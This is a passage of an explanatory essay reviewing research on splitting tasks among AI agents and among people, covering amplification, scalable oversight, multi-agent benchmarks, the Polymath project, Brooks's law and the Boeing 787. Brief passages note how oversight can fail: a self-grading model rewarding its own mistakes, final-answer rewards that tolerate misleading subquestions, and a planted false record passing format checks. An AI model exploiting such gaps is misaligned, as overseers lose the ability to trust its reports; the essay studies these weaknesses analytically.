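Their most useful result for decomposition comes from long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 39 per cent of these alone, 51 per cent with one level of calls, and 66 per cent when it also had hints about how to split the problems. Without the hints, calls raised its score in chess from 37 to 93 per cent but lowered it in mathematics from 26 to 6 per cent and in computer science from 40 to 11. With the hints, it scored higher in mathematics and computer science than it had alone. This agrees with Harth's suspicion that finding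 the split is much of the work, but Zhang and colleagues don't report testing the model with hints and no calls, so the hints may have helped in other ways too.

Models can also learn to split problems into subquestions. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 selected runs in which Qwen3-Coder had managed the work, and its scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28 per cent. They trained only the model at the top of the tree because they thought answering a subquestion takes much the same skill as answering any other question. In the terms of the 2018 loop, they trained H′ and left X unchanged.

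Other methods replace demonstrations with rewards. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a model to ask itself subquestions about an image, and rewards it for using the right format and reaching the correct final answer. The model decides how many subquestions to ask. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one model only to write subquestions and a second that takes them as a guide. Rewarding only the final answer means that nobody has to know how to split the problem, but someone must still know the answer. It also gives up some of the supervision that Reppert and colleagues wanted, because a model that asks a misleading subquestion still gets the full reward if the answer happens to be right.

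*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to split tasks, solve them, and grade the subtasks done by copies of itself. An outside judge helps train the model to write grading criteria, and the model then learns to solve tasks from its own grades. Lyu and colleagues report that this worked better than using the judge's scores directly, and that learning to grade also made the model better at solving. However, the grader and solver share the same weights, so a mistake the model cannot recognise may get a good grade and become more common.

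Doing well on subtasks doesn't guarantee success on the whole task. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 measurement in which models that answered every subquestion correctly still got about 40 per cent of the full questions wrong. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds a similar asymmetry in training. Practice on separate skills is easier to supervise but may not prepare a model for tasks that combine them, where it must also choose the right skills and put them in order.

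A model can also isolate subtasks as it reads. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that open a separate context for each subproblem and return only the answer to the context above. This keeps the contexts short, but an answer can omit important details, and nothing in the context above may reveal the omission. For example, a subproblem about *Pride and Prejudice* might return "she received a proposal", which looks complete but leaves out who proposed and whether she accepted.

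### Supervising long outputs by parts

Some recent work on oversight divides the person's judgement instead of the model's work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a model turns a large request into a tree of small decisions, and the user only has to choose between options or rank them. Someone who wants a website for a clinic might first decide whether patients can book online, then whether they can also cancel online. The system applies each preference to later decisions, so non-experts can direct a project without understanding all of it. This helps them express what they want more than it helps them check whether the finished website keeps patients' records safe, which depends on parts of the site that the questions didn't cover.

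*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests using the book method to summarize the opinions of thousands of citizens. People could check a summary of each batch of opinions, then a summary of those summaries. The losses could be similar to those with books. If 2 per cent of 10,000 people share a concern, batches of 50 will contain about one such person each. Every batch summary could reasonably leave the concern out, and the final report would then omit a concern that 200 people share.

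*Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes a test that could detect some omissions of this kind in AI-generated research. One agent would condense a large collection of papers into a few new ones that are as informative as possible. A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and the first agent would score higher the more accurate those predictions were. People would have less to read and fewer results whose errors might be related. But if the original papers share a mistake, a faithful condensed version will repeat it.

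### Whether anyone trains models by amplification

The 2018 experiment completed the original cycle of amplification and distillation without an answer key, but a program took the person's role. Wu and colleagues split books by a fixed procedure and never trained a model to summarise a book in one step. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger one, but it still needs the tree to answer each question. The self-questioning model learns from known answers.

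The plans remain more ambitious than the experiments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes to reduce any question that is too hard to supervise to questions that its authors "hypothesize can be supervised". *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) says only that repeated amplification and distillation of language models "may be possible". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, there was no known documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. Companies keep much of their training secret, so some may have used these methods without disclosing it.

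Wu and colleagues did not distil their tree into a single model, partly because that model would have needed a very large context. This obstacle is now smaller, since GPT-5's context of 272,000 tokens can hold a typical novel. Researchers could now train a model on the tree's summaries, give it whole books as input, and test whether it also learns the tree's mistakes about who proposed to whom.

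## Experiments comparing one AI agent with several

Most people who split a task among AI agents want a better answer, rather than results to train a model on. They might also get a better answer by giving the whole task to a single agent. A fair comparison gives the single agent and the team the same model, tools and budget, because a team that does more computation may win for that reason alone.

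*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement of agents and a set of tasks. Researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks, and eight of the models on two more. They used five arrangements:

- a single agent
- three independent agents, whose outputs a final step joins without comparing them
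- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator (an agent that manages others) divides the task among three agents and checks their work
- a decentralised team of three agents that debate and settle on an answer
- a hybrid team, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between the agents.

### Financial analysis and Minecraft

The table gives average success rates for three of the arrangements.

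| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Tasks at a computer terminal | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

On financial analysis, the centralised team succeeded 80.8 per cent more often than the single agent, a gain of 28 percentage points. On crafting, every team did worse than the single agent, by 39 per cent for the hybrid and up to 70 per cent for independent agents. Decentralised teams did best on web research and office tasks, but only by about three points. Averaged over all tasks and teams, the change relative to the single agent was −0.3 per cent. The software and terminal results are rough because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so the margin of error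 is about 20 points either way.

The agents' records show why the two extremes differ. On questions about a merger, a single agent searched the news and then the company's filings, but covered too little. In the centralised team, one agent researched news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effect on operations. None needed the others' findings, and the orchestrator combined the three reports.

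To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into the crafting grid and made the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, though every agent could already see the inventory. Two of the three did nothing useful, and the messages between them used up tokens.

This was a bad division, but as with Parnas's index program, that doesn't prove the task is indivisible. The experiment's rules also made sequential work harder for teams. A single agent could take ten steps in a row, while an agent in a centralised team had to stop after three and wait for the next round. The results are good evidence that standard teams do badly at short sequential jobs, but weaker evidence about teams designed for such jobs.

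It is also unclear whether the budgets were equal. According to the paper, every arrangement had the same number of reasoning tokens, on average 4,800 per attempt. A single agent took about 7 turns and a hybrid team about 44, which leaves about 670 tokens per turn for the agent and 110 for the team. Such short turns would explain why teams reasoned poorly on hard sequential steps. But the paper also reports that the single agent had three times as many successes per thousand tokens as the centralised team, although their overall success rates were nearly identical. This is consistent with an equal budget only if that budget leaves out some of the tokens that teams used.

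### What the error figures measure

The researchers report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, relative to a single agent. Independent teams can't have given 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, since single agents already failed on more than half the tasks.

The usual way to compare errors is to divide the team's failure rate by the single agent's. Independent teams failed 63.0 per cent of the time and single agents 53.4 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. For centralised teams the ratio is almost exactly 1. The much larger figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on an analysis of the tokens in the agents' records.

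That estimate is hard to interpret. Independent agents exchange no messages, and the researchers counted no coordination failures among them, yet these agents scored highest on a measure of the work that such failures create. The measure also didn't help predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the arrangements.

The counts of particular mistakes are better evidence that a central check helps. The rate at which teams omitted facts they had already established was 24 per cent for independent teams and 8 per cent for centralised ones. More communication didn't always reduce mistakes, though. Agents misread messages or interfered with one another's work at a rate of 12 per cent in hybrid teams and 2 per cent in centralised ones.

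### Choosing an arrangement in advance

The researchers also built a formula intended to help developers choose which arrangement to use. It combines the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success rate on the task and several features of each arrangement.

This formula accounts for only 37 per cent of the variation in performance (R² = 0.373). Yet on configurations that were not used to fit it, it picks the best of the five arrangements 87 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess. This is possible because choosing the best arrangement requires only the right order, not accurate scores. For example, a formula that overestimated every arrangement's score by exactly 20 points would still pick the best one.

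The held-back cases came from the same six sets of tasks, so the formula already used data on how teams affect performance on each kind of task. It did worse when the researchers applied it to three newer models on web research. For all three, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best, with a success rate of 56 per cent. The hybrids scored between 39 and 44 per cent, below the best team for each model, which scored 48 to 50.

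### Bridge edges

A developer also can't use a formula based on averages to decide where to split a particular task. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, look at the individual steps instead. They draw an arrow from an earlier step to a later one if removing the earlier result from the agent's context would make the later action noticeably worse. A bridge edge is an arrow whose removal leaves the steps in two unconnected groups.

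Suppose an agent is organising a public talk. In step 1 it lists the available rooms, and in step 2 it compares their prices. In step 3 it uses both the list and the prices to book a room. In step 4 it writes an invitation that names the room, in step 5 it designs a poster from the invitation, and in step 6 it checks the poster against the invitation. The arrows are

1 → 2, 1 → 3, 2 → 3, 3 → 4, 4 → 5, 4 → 6, 5 → 6.

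Arrow 3 → 4 is the only bridge, meaning the only arrow whose removal would split the six steps into two unconnected groups, the booking and the publicity. One agent could therefore book the room and another could handle the publicity, knowing only which room was booked.

Splitting there also shortens the contexts. If each step adds one page, which the agent rereads at every later step, a single agent rereads 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 pages. Two agents each reread three pages of their own work, and the publicity agent also reads the booking at each of its three steps, so the total is 9. Yuan and colleagues prove that a cut at a bridge never increases this total if the arrows are known and the agents don't compress their contexts.

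The definition is based on the number of arrows, not on how much information each one carries. If the poster also has to state the price of the room, there is an arrow from step 2 to step 5, and 3 → 4 is no longer a bridge, even though the publicity agent would need only one more number. On the other hand, a bridge might carry a 300-page draft, which would take a lot of work to hand off.

If each step in a chain needs only the previous step's result, every link in the chain is a bridge. The million-step puzzle, in which each agent passed the complete state to the next, is such a chain. Dividing the chain among agents saves no time, but it keeps each agent's context short.

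The remaining danger in a long chain is a single mistake. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, a run of a million steps is free of mistakes only 37 per cent of the time. Copies could reduce the error rate by voting on each step until one answer is k votes ahead. If there are two possible answers and each copy independently picks the wrong one with probability ε, the wrong answer wins with probability

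εᵏ / [εᵏ + (1 − ε)ᵏ].

With an error rate of 1 per cent, a lead of three votes again gives a 36 per cent chance of a perfect run, while a lead of four gives 99 per cent. A lead of four takes about four calls per step. Voting has the same limits here as in reliability amplification. It also requires that somebody already know how to break the task into such steps.

### Splitting at predicted bridges

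The complete set of arrows can't be drawn until the task is finished, so Yuan and colleagues built SAIGE, a system that tries to predict bridges during the work. When it predicts that only one later part of the task will need the current result, it creates a new agent for that part. Agents retrieve results from one another as needed instead of receiving everything at the start. The parent agent waits while the new one works, so any improvement comes from shorter contexts, not parallel work.

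The experiments compared SAIGE with a single agent and with three existing methods for building teams. Teams had at most four agents. The tasks were doing jobs at a computer terminal, writing a whole code library from a description, producing research reports, and completing everyday assignments that can involve files and images. Scores are out of 100.

| Task | Model | One agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
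|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Terminal | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Code library | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Code library | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Research reports | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |
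| Everyday | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

On both coding tasks, all three existing methods did worse than a single agent, whichever model they used. SAIGE came close to the single agent on these tasks but didn't clearly beat it. It had a large advantage only on everyday tasks.

Yuan and colleagues attribute this pattern to coding tasks having fewer bridges, and they illustrate it with two runs. In the terminal run, many steps relied on results from much earlier, while in the everyday run most steps needed only the most recent results.

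Identifying bridges accurately probably explains only part of SAIGE's advantage. On everyday tasks with DeepSeek, one existing method identified bridges about as accurately overall as SAIGE but scored 60 to SAIGE's 72. SAIGE made fewer cuts where there was no bridge, and such cuts may matter more than missed bridges. Retrieval also contributed, since SAIGE's score fell to 66 without it.

A terminal task shows how dividing work badly can trap agents in a loop. The agents had to build the game *Doom* for a simulated processor. The right build settings depended on the simulator's memory layout, which the agents could find by inspecting the simulator, but the team's plan left out this dependency. One agent kept changing settings unrelated to the problem, while another kept testing the result and asking for a new build. Both did their own jobs sensibly, but neither had the information needed to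 end the loop.

On research and everyday tasks, single agents were more likely than groups of agents to lose track of the work as their contexts filled and to stop before finishing.

### More agents and more layers

Adding agents can raise a team's score up to a point and then lower it. SAIGE's score on everyday tasks with DeepSeek rose from 62.5 with at most two agents to 71.8 with four, then fell to 64.0 with six. The team of six also read almost twice as many tokens as the team of four. These tasks had an average of 2.8 bridges, which would divide them into nearly four pieces, so additional agents would have had no natural piece to work on.

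Letting helpers create their own helpers also lowered the score. With a maximum of four agents, it fell from 71.8 with one layer of helpers to 66.4 with two and 63.2 with three. This is some evidence against deeper recursion helping present systems, but it is little evidence about the vast trees in the theory of amplification. Four agents in three layers form nearly a single chain, with hardly any more capacity than four agents in one layer.

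Communication overhead also grows faster than the number of agents. In the Google and MIT experiments, a single agent took about 7 turns per task, and a curve fitted to the results gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. On a fixed budget, that leaves little reasoning per turn. The best team size varied with the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved up to seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size.

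For one set of results, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* paired a strong and a weak model from the same company on web research. In all three pairings, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers, but only by 2 to 5 percentage points. If Harth is right that finding a split is most of the work, a team should benefit more from a strong orchestrator than from strong workers, the opposite of this result. With 100 questions in the set, differences that small could be chance. Questions that an agent can answer by finding the right pages may also be much easier to divide than the problems Harth had in mind.

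### One tax decision, divided five ways

Methods for building teams of agents differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of splitting the work. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, changed only how many workers shared the same five subtasks. The task was to determine the value-added tax (VAT) on 40 invented sales, some of them across borders. The subtasks were to classify the goods or services, decide which country's tax applied, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the customer had to account for the tax instead of the supplier. A rule-based program supplied the correct answers, and every arrangement attempted each case five times.

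One worker doing all five subtasks under an orchestrator was right 72 per cent of the time. Two or three workers were right 83 per cent of the time, and five workers 77 per cent. A single agent with no orchestrator scored 75.5 per cent. None of the main comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and Santos estimated that confirming effects of this size would take about 90 cases.

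When one worker did everything under the orchestrator, 23 of its 56 wrong runs first went wrong at the choice of country. With five workers, the finest split, 39 of the 46 wrong runs first went wrong at the last subtask, where one worker had to reconcile four records that others had written. The finest split therefore mostly moved errors from the choice of country to the last subtask. Two workers avoided early mistakes about the country and made fewer mistakes at the end.

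In one of Santos's disruption tests, the worker handling a chosen subtask lost its connection and had to start again. Most arrangements recovered to about their normal accuracy, but the lone worker under the orchestrator improved from 72 to 88 per cent, the best result in the study. It used nearly three times its normal number of tokens, enough for roughly two more complete attempts. This shows that extra attempts at the whole task can help as much as dividing it. It doesn't show that one worker uses tokens more efficiently, because the team of two normally used less than half as many as the lone worker did in this test.

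In another test, Santos replaced one correct record with a false one in the proper format. Accuracy fell to 41 per cent for the lone worker, 35 per cent for two or three workers, and 31 per cent for five. The automatic checks examined whether records were complete and consistent with the rule they cited, so most of the false records passed, and later workers treated them as fact. The ordinary single agent was the most accurate, at 56 per cent, but Santos altered its record only after it had finished, when the change could no longer affect the rest of its answer.

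The usefulness of a central check therefore depends on what the orchestrator checks. Comparing agents' claims with the evidence might have caught the false record, but checking only the form of an answer gives other agents a reason to trust a mistake.

### What a layer of agents loses and protects

An extra layer of agents can lose true findings as well as pass on false ones. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, models a task as N findings that have to reach an agent at the top. With k layers of reading and summarising, the expected number that arrive is about

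0.571ᵏ × 0.939ᵏ⁻¹ × N⁰·⁶⁶.

The factor 0.571 is the chance that a single finding survives one layer, and 0.939 is the chance that an agent understands its instructions correctly. The last term accounts for agents overlooking a larger share of findings when there are more of them, and it does not depend on the number of layers.

Out of 100 findings, about 12 would reach the top if one agent read everything, and about 6 with a layer of agents below it. Each further layer loses a little under half of what remains. Giving every agent a small, clean context doesn't prevent this, because the losses from crowding at each layer multiply to the same total.

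In the model, two layers help because the top agent reads about 10 summaries instead of 100 findings. If each item independently had a 1 per cent chance of misleading it, the chance of at least one misleading item would fall from 63 to 10 per cent. According to He, an error in a temporary agent's context disappears when that agent finishes, whereas the top agent keeps its context throughout the job.

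The VAT experiment shows when this argument fails. The false record outlasted the worker that supposedly wrote it because it was part of what that worker passed on. A layer of agents protects the top-level agent from errors only if the summaries it receives leave those errors out. Persuasive mistakes may be the least likely to be left out, as Wentworth feared about HCH.

The size of the loss is uncertain too. He estimated 0.571 from 550 searches that returned exactly one result, by checking whether the agent mentioned that result in its next turn. This method counts an agent that rightly ignored a useless page as having lost a finding. The agents were also working alone and reading search results, not managing other agents and reading their reports. A handoff can lose much less when somebody knows what the next agent needs, as the designers of the notes did in Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment.

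He also calculated how the two systems compare when they spend the same amount. A single agent becomes more expensive as it rereads a growing context, so a team with two layers can examine more material on the same budget. He estimates that the team starts to deliver more findings than the single agent at a size of about 400. Below that size, the extra layer loses more findings than the savings add.

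### Whether stronger agents need teams less

If teams mainly make up for the weaknesses of single agents, their advantage over single agents should shrink as models improve. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna was the stronger single agent on everyday tasks. SAIGE raised its score by 12 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 18. On research reports, the gains were 2.9 points for Luna and 3.7 for DeepSeek.

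Part of this is because an agent with a higher score has less room to improve. The share of missed points that a team recovers is a more informative measure. On everyday tasks, SAIGE recovered 39 per cent of the points that DeepSeek had missed alone and 32 per cent of those that Luna had missed, so the team's advantage was still slightly smaller for Luna, the stronger agent. The existing methods also lowered Luna's score less than DeepSeek's on terminal tasks, so a stronger model may be better at working in a team as well as alone.

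*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* proposes that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. In the software and terminal tasks, this rule matched the results in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. But a single agent's success rate was below the threshold on the financial tasks, which were easy to divide, and above it on the crafting tasks, which were sequential. Either the success rate or the ease of division could therefore explain why teams helped with the financial tasks and hurt with the crafting tasks.

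The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than the paper suggests. The threshold depends on an interaction in the formula: extra agents add less when the single agent already does well. That interaction was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks. Two related results were still significant. Success rates were higher on tasks that single agents found easier, but that does not by itself mean that teams add less there. Arrangements with more error amplification also lost more on these easier tasks. This is closer to the claim, but it relies on the measure of error amplification, which is hard to interpret.

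The three newer models provide a more direct comparison, because they had the same score for general ability but did not do equally well alone on web research:

| Model | One agent | Best team | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 14 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 14 |

The best teams performed at nearly the same level, so models that were weaker alone tended to gain more. Three models on one set of tasks can't establish a general rule, and choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results makes the gains look larger. Still, how well each model did alone on these tasks was a better guide to its gain than its general ability, which would have led a developer to expect all three to benefit equally.

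## Large projects divided among many people

Experiments with volunteers and AI agents mostly use tasks that last minutes or hours. Mathematicians, programmers and engineers have divided work that takes months or years, and some have left detailed records.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about open science, wrote in a 2011 book that it helps large groups solve problems together if the work comes in separate modules, people can make small contributions, and everyone accepts the same standards for judging those contributions. For example, historians could easily divide a century by decade, but if they disagree about what counts as evidence, their chapters won't form a single account.

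### A proof in blog comments

On 27 January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers invited his blog's readers to solve a research problem together in the comments, an experiment he called the Polymath project. People had already divided some mathematical work, such as the search for large prime numbers, among thousands of computers. In a passage that Nielsen quoted in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, Gowers asked instead about problems that don't naturally split into a vast number of subtasks.

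Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem. One case of it concerns strings of the digits 1, 2 and 3. The template 1x3x gives the strings 1131, 1232 and 1333 when x takes each value in turn, and mathematicians call such a trio a line. If the strings are long enough, any selection of a fixed share of them, say 1 per cent, must contain a line. A proof had existed since 1991, but it relied on advanced methods from other areas of mathematics, and he wanted a more elementary one.

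In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments for the Polymath project, according to a *Nature* article by Gowers and Nielsen excerpted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009). By then the group had proved the special case they started with, and the proof extended to the whole theorem. The proof used a different approach from the one Gowers had suggested at the start, as Nielsen noted in *The Polymath project* (2009). If Gowers had divided his original plan into subtasks on the first day, participants would probably have spent much of their time on pieces that the proof didn't need.

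Although 27 people contributed, six professional mathematicians did most of the work, according to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors but ended up with "a handful, all of whom I knew personally". Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, found that a small percentage of users wrote most of the content, but that almost everyone contributed something highly influential.

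The participants could also read everything, since their comments came to 170,000 words, or about 4,600 a day. Gowers thought that this openness saved time, because one expert can often see that another's promising idea is a dead end before anyone spends weeks on it. Polymath is therefore good evidence that experts can think together, but weak evidence for factored cognition, in which each worker sees only a fragment. The need to read everything also limits the size of the group, because at the same rate per person, a thousand participants would have written 170,000 words every day. Even with 27 participants, turning hundreds of comments into a paper took longer than finding the proof.

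Later Polymath projects varied widely in success. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, compares them with "mini-polymaths", in which people used the same format to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Every mini-polymath solved its problem. A smaller group dominated the discussions in the research projects than in the mini-polymaths. The researchers also found that graduate students in applied mathematics had difficulty picking out the comments that participants had marked as highlights, and the best algorithms did about as well as the students. A coordinator who reads only a few contributions from each solver could therefore easily miss the important one.

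### Twenty-two million questions

Terence Tao, who had worked on Polymath, later led a project with a very different structure. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty contributors studied magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into one, such as the whole numbers with addition. A law is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x. Law A implies law B if every magma that satisfies A also satisfies B.

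There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. The contributors wanted to know which of them imply which others, which makes

4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942

questions. The project began in September 2024, and by 14 April 2025 it had answered them all.

One counterexample can answer many of these questions. The operation x ◇ y = x, which always returns the element on the left, satisfies the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, but not the commutative law, so associativity doesn't imply commutativity. A magma that satisfies 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594 settles 459,400 questions. A computer search through all magmas with up to four elements found 524 that together refuted 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so the 8.2 million true implications needed only 10,657 direct proofs.

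The questions were therefore closely related, but this helped the project. Correct proofs can't contradict each other, so contributors could work on any question without first agreeing on an interface with the people working on the rest. In a shared translation, by contrast, two translators' word choices can each be acceptable and still conflict.

Participants also didn't need to trust one another, because they wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An organiser posted a task, and a contributor claimed it by leaving a comment. Software allowed only one claim at a time. The contributor then submitted a proof, which the organisers reviewed before adding it to the project. In Polymath, people had to judge each contribution themselves, which Bolan and colleagues thought would be impossible with over twenty million statements.

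Some of the separate questions could be settled together, though. Nobody had proofs in advance, so the organisers couldn't draw up a complete plan. Progress often came when a contributor found an idea that let automated provers settle a whole class of questions. All the general methods failed on perhaps two dozen of the false implications. The hardest took several months, and its proof needed just over 4,000 lines of Lean, written by several people. Sharing out the millions of easier questions did not make that one easier. When contributors asked the same questions about finite magmas only, nobody could settle one implication or its mirror image.

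Lean also can't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Automatic checking removed most of the risk of accepting proofs from strangers, but the project's maintainers still had to understand the mathematics, the software and the overall plan. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the senior scientists in a large experiment for this reason. The project started with a small team of maintainers and made some choices that were hard to undo. For example, contributors developed a theory of "free magmas" before realising that Lean's standard library already had one, and by then replacing their version was too much work.

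### Adding programmers to a late project

Brooks's book on software projects is best known for the claim that adding people to a late project makes it later. This is now called Brooks's law. If everyone in a group of n people has to communicate with everyone else, there are

n(n − 1)/2

links between them. Ten people have 45 links, and twenty have 190. Newcomers also need training, which takes up the time of the people who already understand the work.

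Adding programmers to a project saves less time the later they join. For example, say five programmers have two months of work left, or ten person-months. Their manager adds five more, and each newcomer needs the full attention of one experienced programmer for the first month, so nothing gets finished that month. The ten then need another month for the remaining ten person-months, so they finish when the original five would have, and any extra communication makes them finish later. If the original team had four months of work left, the same addition would let them finish a month sooner.

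Researchers have tried to measure how team size affects output using GitHub, a website that stores code and records who changed it, but their early results conflicted. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) reports that Sornette and colleagues found that output grew more than proportionally with team size in 104 of 164 projects. Scholtes and colleagues then found that it grew less than proportionally in all 58 projects they studied.

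Most of Sornette's projects had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes deliberately chose larger ones. Gut and Goldman applied each method to the other group's projects and concluded that the difference in project size explained only part of the disagreement. Sornette's team had apparently averaged only the statistically significant slopes, which excluded slopes near zero. If three periods give slopes of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.2, the average is 0.5, and output grows much more slowly than the team. Without the two small slopes, the average is 1.2, and larger teams look more productive per person. Scholtes's method was biased in the other direction because the first few days of a project strongly influenced the result.

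Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tried to avoid such problems by sampling 201 projects across the whole range of team sizes, from 2 to 1,711 people. Doubling a team's size was associated with a 22 to 30 per cent fall in output per member, after allowing for how many colleagues' code each developer edited and how often. The doubled team would still produce 40 to 56 per cent more in total. Without those allowances, the figures imply a smaller fall of 13 to 21 per cent. Team size alone explained little of the difference between projects.

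Even this decline may be partly unrelated to coordination. Gote and colleagues counted everyone who contributed code during a 42-week period as a member of the team. If ten regular developers make 100 changes each and 90 visitors make one each, counting the visitors lowers average output from 100 changes to about 11, although nobody has slowed down. The study also measured changes to code, not how useful they were. It supports the idea that larger teams have diminishing returns, but it doesn't test Brooks's law as he stated it, because it compared teams of different sizes and didn't test what happens when a late project adds people.

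A study's conclusions can also depend on the tool used to extract its data. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated three earlier studies of software projects with four different extraction tools. The main conclusions of two studies held with every tool, but in the third the differences between tools were large enough to change the conclusion.

### How open-source projects limit communication

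A thousand people have 499,500 possible links between pairs, far more than any project could maintain. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose to change, have found ways to work without most of these links.

One is to let a few people do most of the work. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), by Maillart and Sornette, cites research in which a core team writes up to 90 per cent of a project's code. Gut and Goldman describe a measure of this concentration that Murić and colleagues used. If fᵢ is the share of the work that person i does, the effective team size is

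2ᴴ, where H = −Σ fᵢ log₂ fᵢ.

Ten people who share the work equally have an effective team size of 10. If one of them does 90 per cent of the work and the others share the rest equally, the effective size is about 1.7. Among projects with fewer than 20 contributors, those with a smaller effective size tended to be more productive. This pattern resembles the "surgical team" that Brooks recommended, in which a few specialists write most of the code and the others support them.

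Small, well-defined tasks help too. Many projects keep a public list of known bugs, and Nielsen pointed out that a newcomer who picks one has less to learn and fewer other contributors to follow. Linux, an operating system with several thousand contributors, has a very broad goal, but it produces many focused problems that people can work on in parallel.

The GitHub data are consistent with such limits. In teams of up to about 50 people, developers in larger teams edited the code of more colleagues. Beyond that size, the number stayed about the same. Gote and colleagues also found that output was lower where a larger share of developers' edits were to other people's code. This fits Parnas's rule of hiding each difficult decision in one module. However, developers who edited the code of more colleagues tended to produce more. The most active developers may come across more of other people's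 code, so this doesn't show that adding links between developers would raise output.

### An aircraft with parts from around the world

Software teams can correct a bad module by editing its code, but manufacturers often discover a bad division of work when physical parts are already on their way to the assembly line, as Boeing did with its 787 Dreamliner.

Boeing made outside companies around the world responsible for major structures and systems and took on the job of integrating them. The University of Maryland's *Lessons from Boeing’s 787 Dreamliner and 737 MAX* (2026) summarises a study in which Michael Pecht's team concluded that this arrangement made coordination more complex and made it harder for Boeing to keep quality consistent. The arrangement also gave suppliers opportunities to put their own interests first.

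Some of the trouble appeared only when engineers considered the parts together. The trade magazine Design News reported that Boeing used virtual models so that teams could design different parts at the same time. The joints on both wings then did not perform as the models had predicted. In effect, the models were part of the interface between teams. If an interface contains a mistake, everyone can follow it correctly and the assembled product can still fail, just as a wrong translation in a shared glossary would mislead all ten translators.

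Boeing also knew too little about what was happening in its suppliers' factories. Scott Carson, who ran its commercial aircraft division, said that better insight would have let the company help suppliers understand the challenges. *Managing a Global Partnership Model* (Kotha and Srikanth, 2013) also emphasises how much partners could see of each other's activities and knowledge. A client who receives only finished parts may learn of a problem too late to change the parts around it.

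Suppliers with the same goals could still have relied on the same faulty model of a wing joint. Dividing the design also didn't cause every delay. Some plants had cut their capacity after demand fell in 2003 and 2004 and hadn't restored it in time. A company that designed the whole aircraft itself could have run short of the same components.

### Researchers who don't "stack"

AI alignment researchers disagree about which problems to solve and what a solution would look like, whereas aircraft engineers at least agree on what a wing joint should do.

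In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that skilled alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. He had noticed that talented newcomers with their own vision usually started a new line of research instead of speeding up an existing one. Assistants could help a leading researcher go faster, but he didn't see the leaders combining their efforts, so he expected the work to need many years in sequence, however many people joined.

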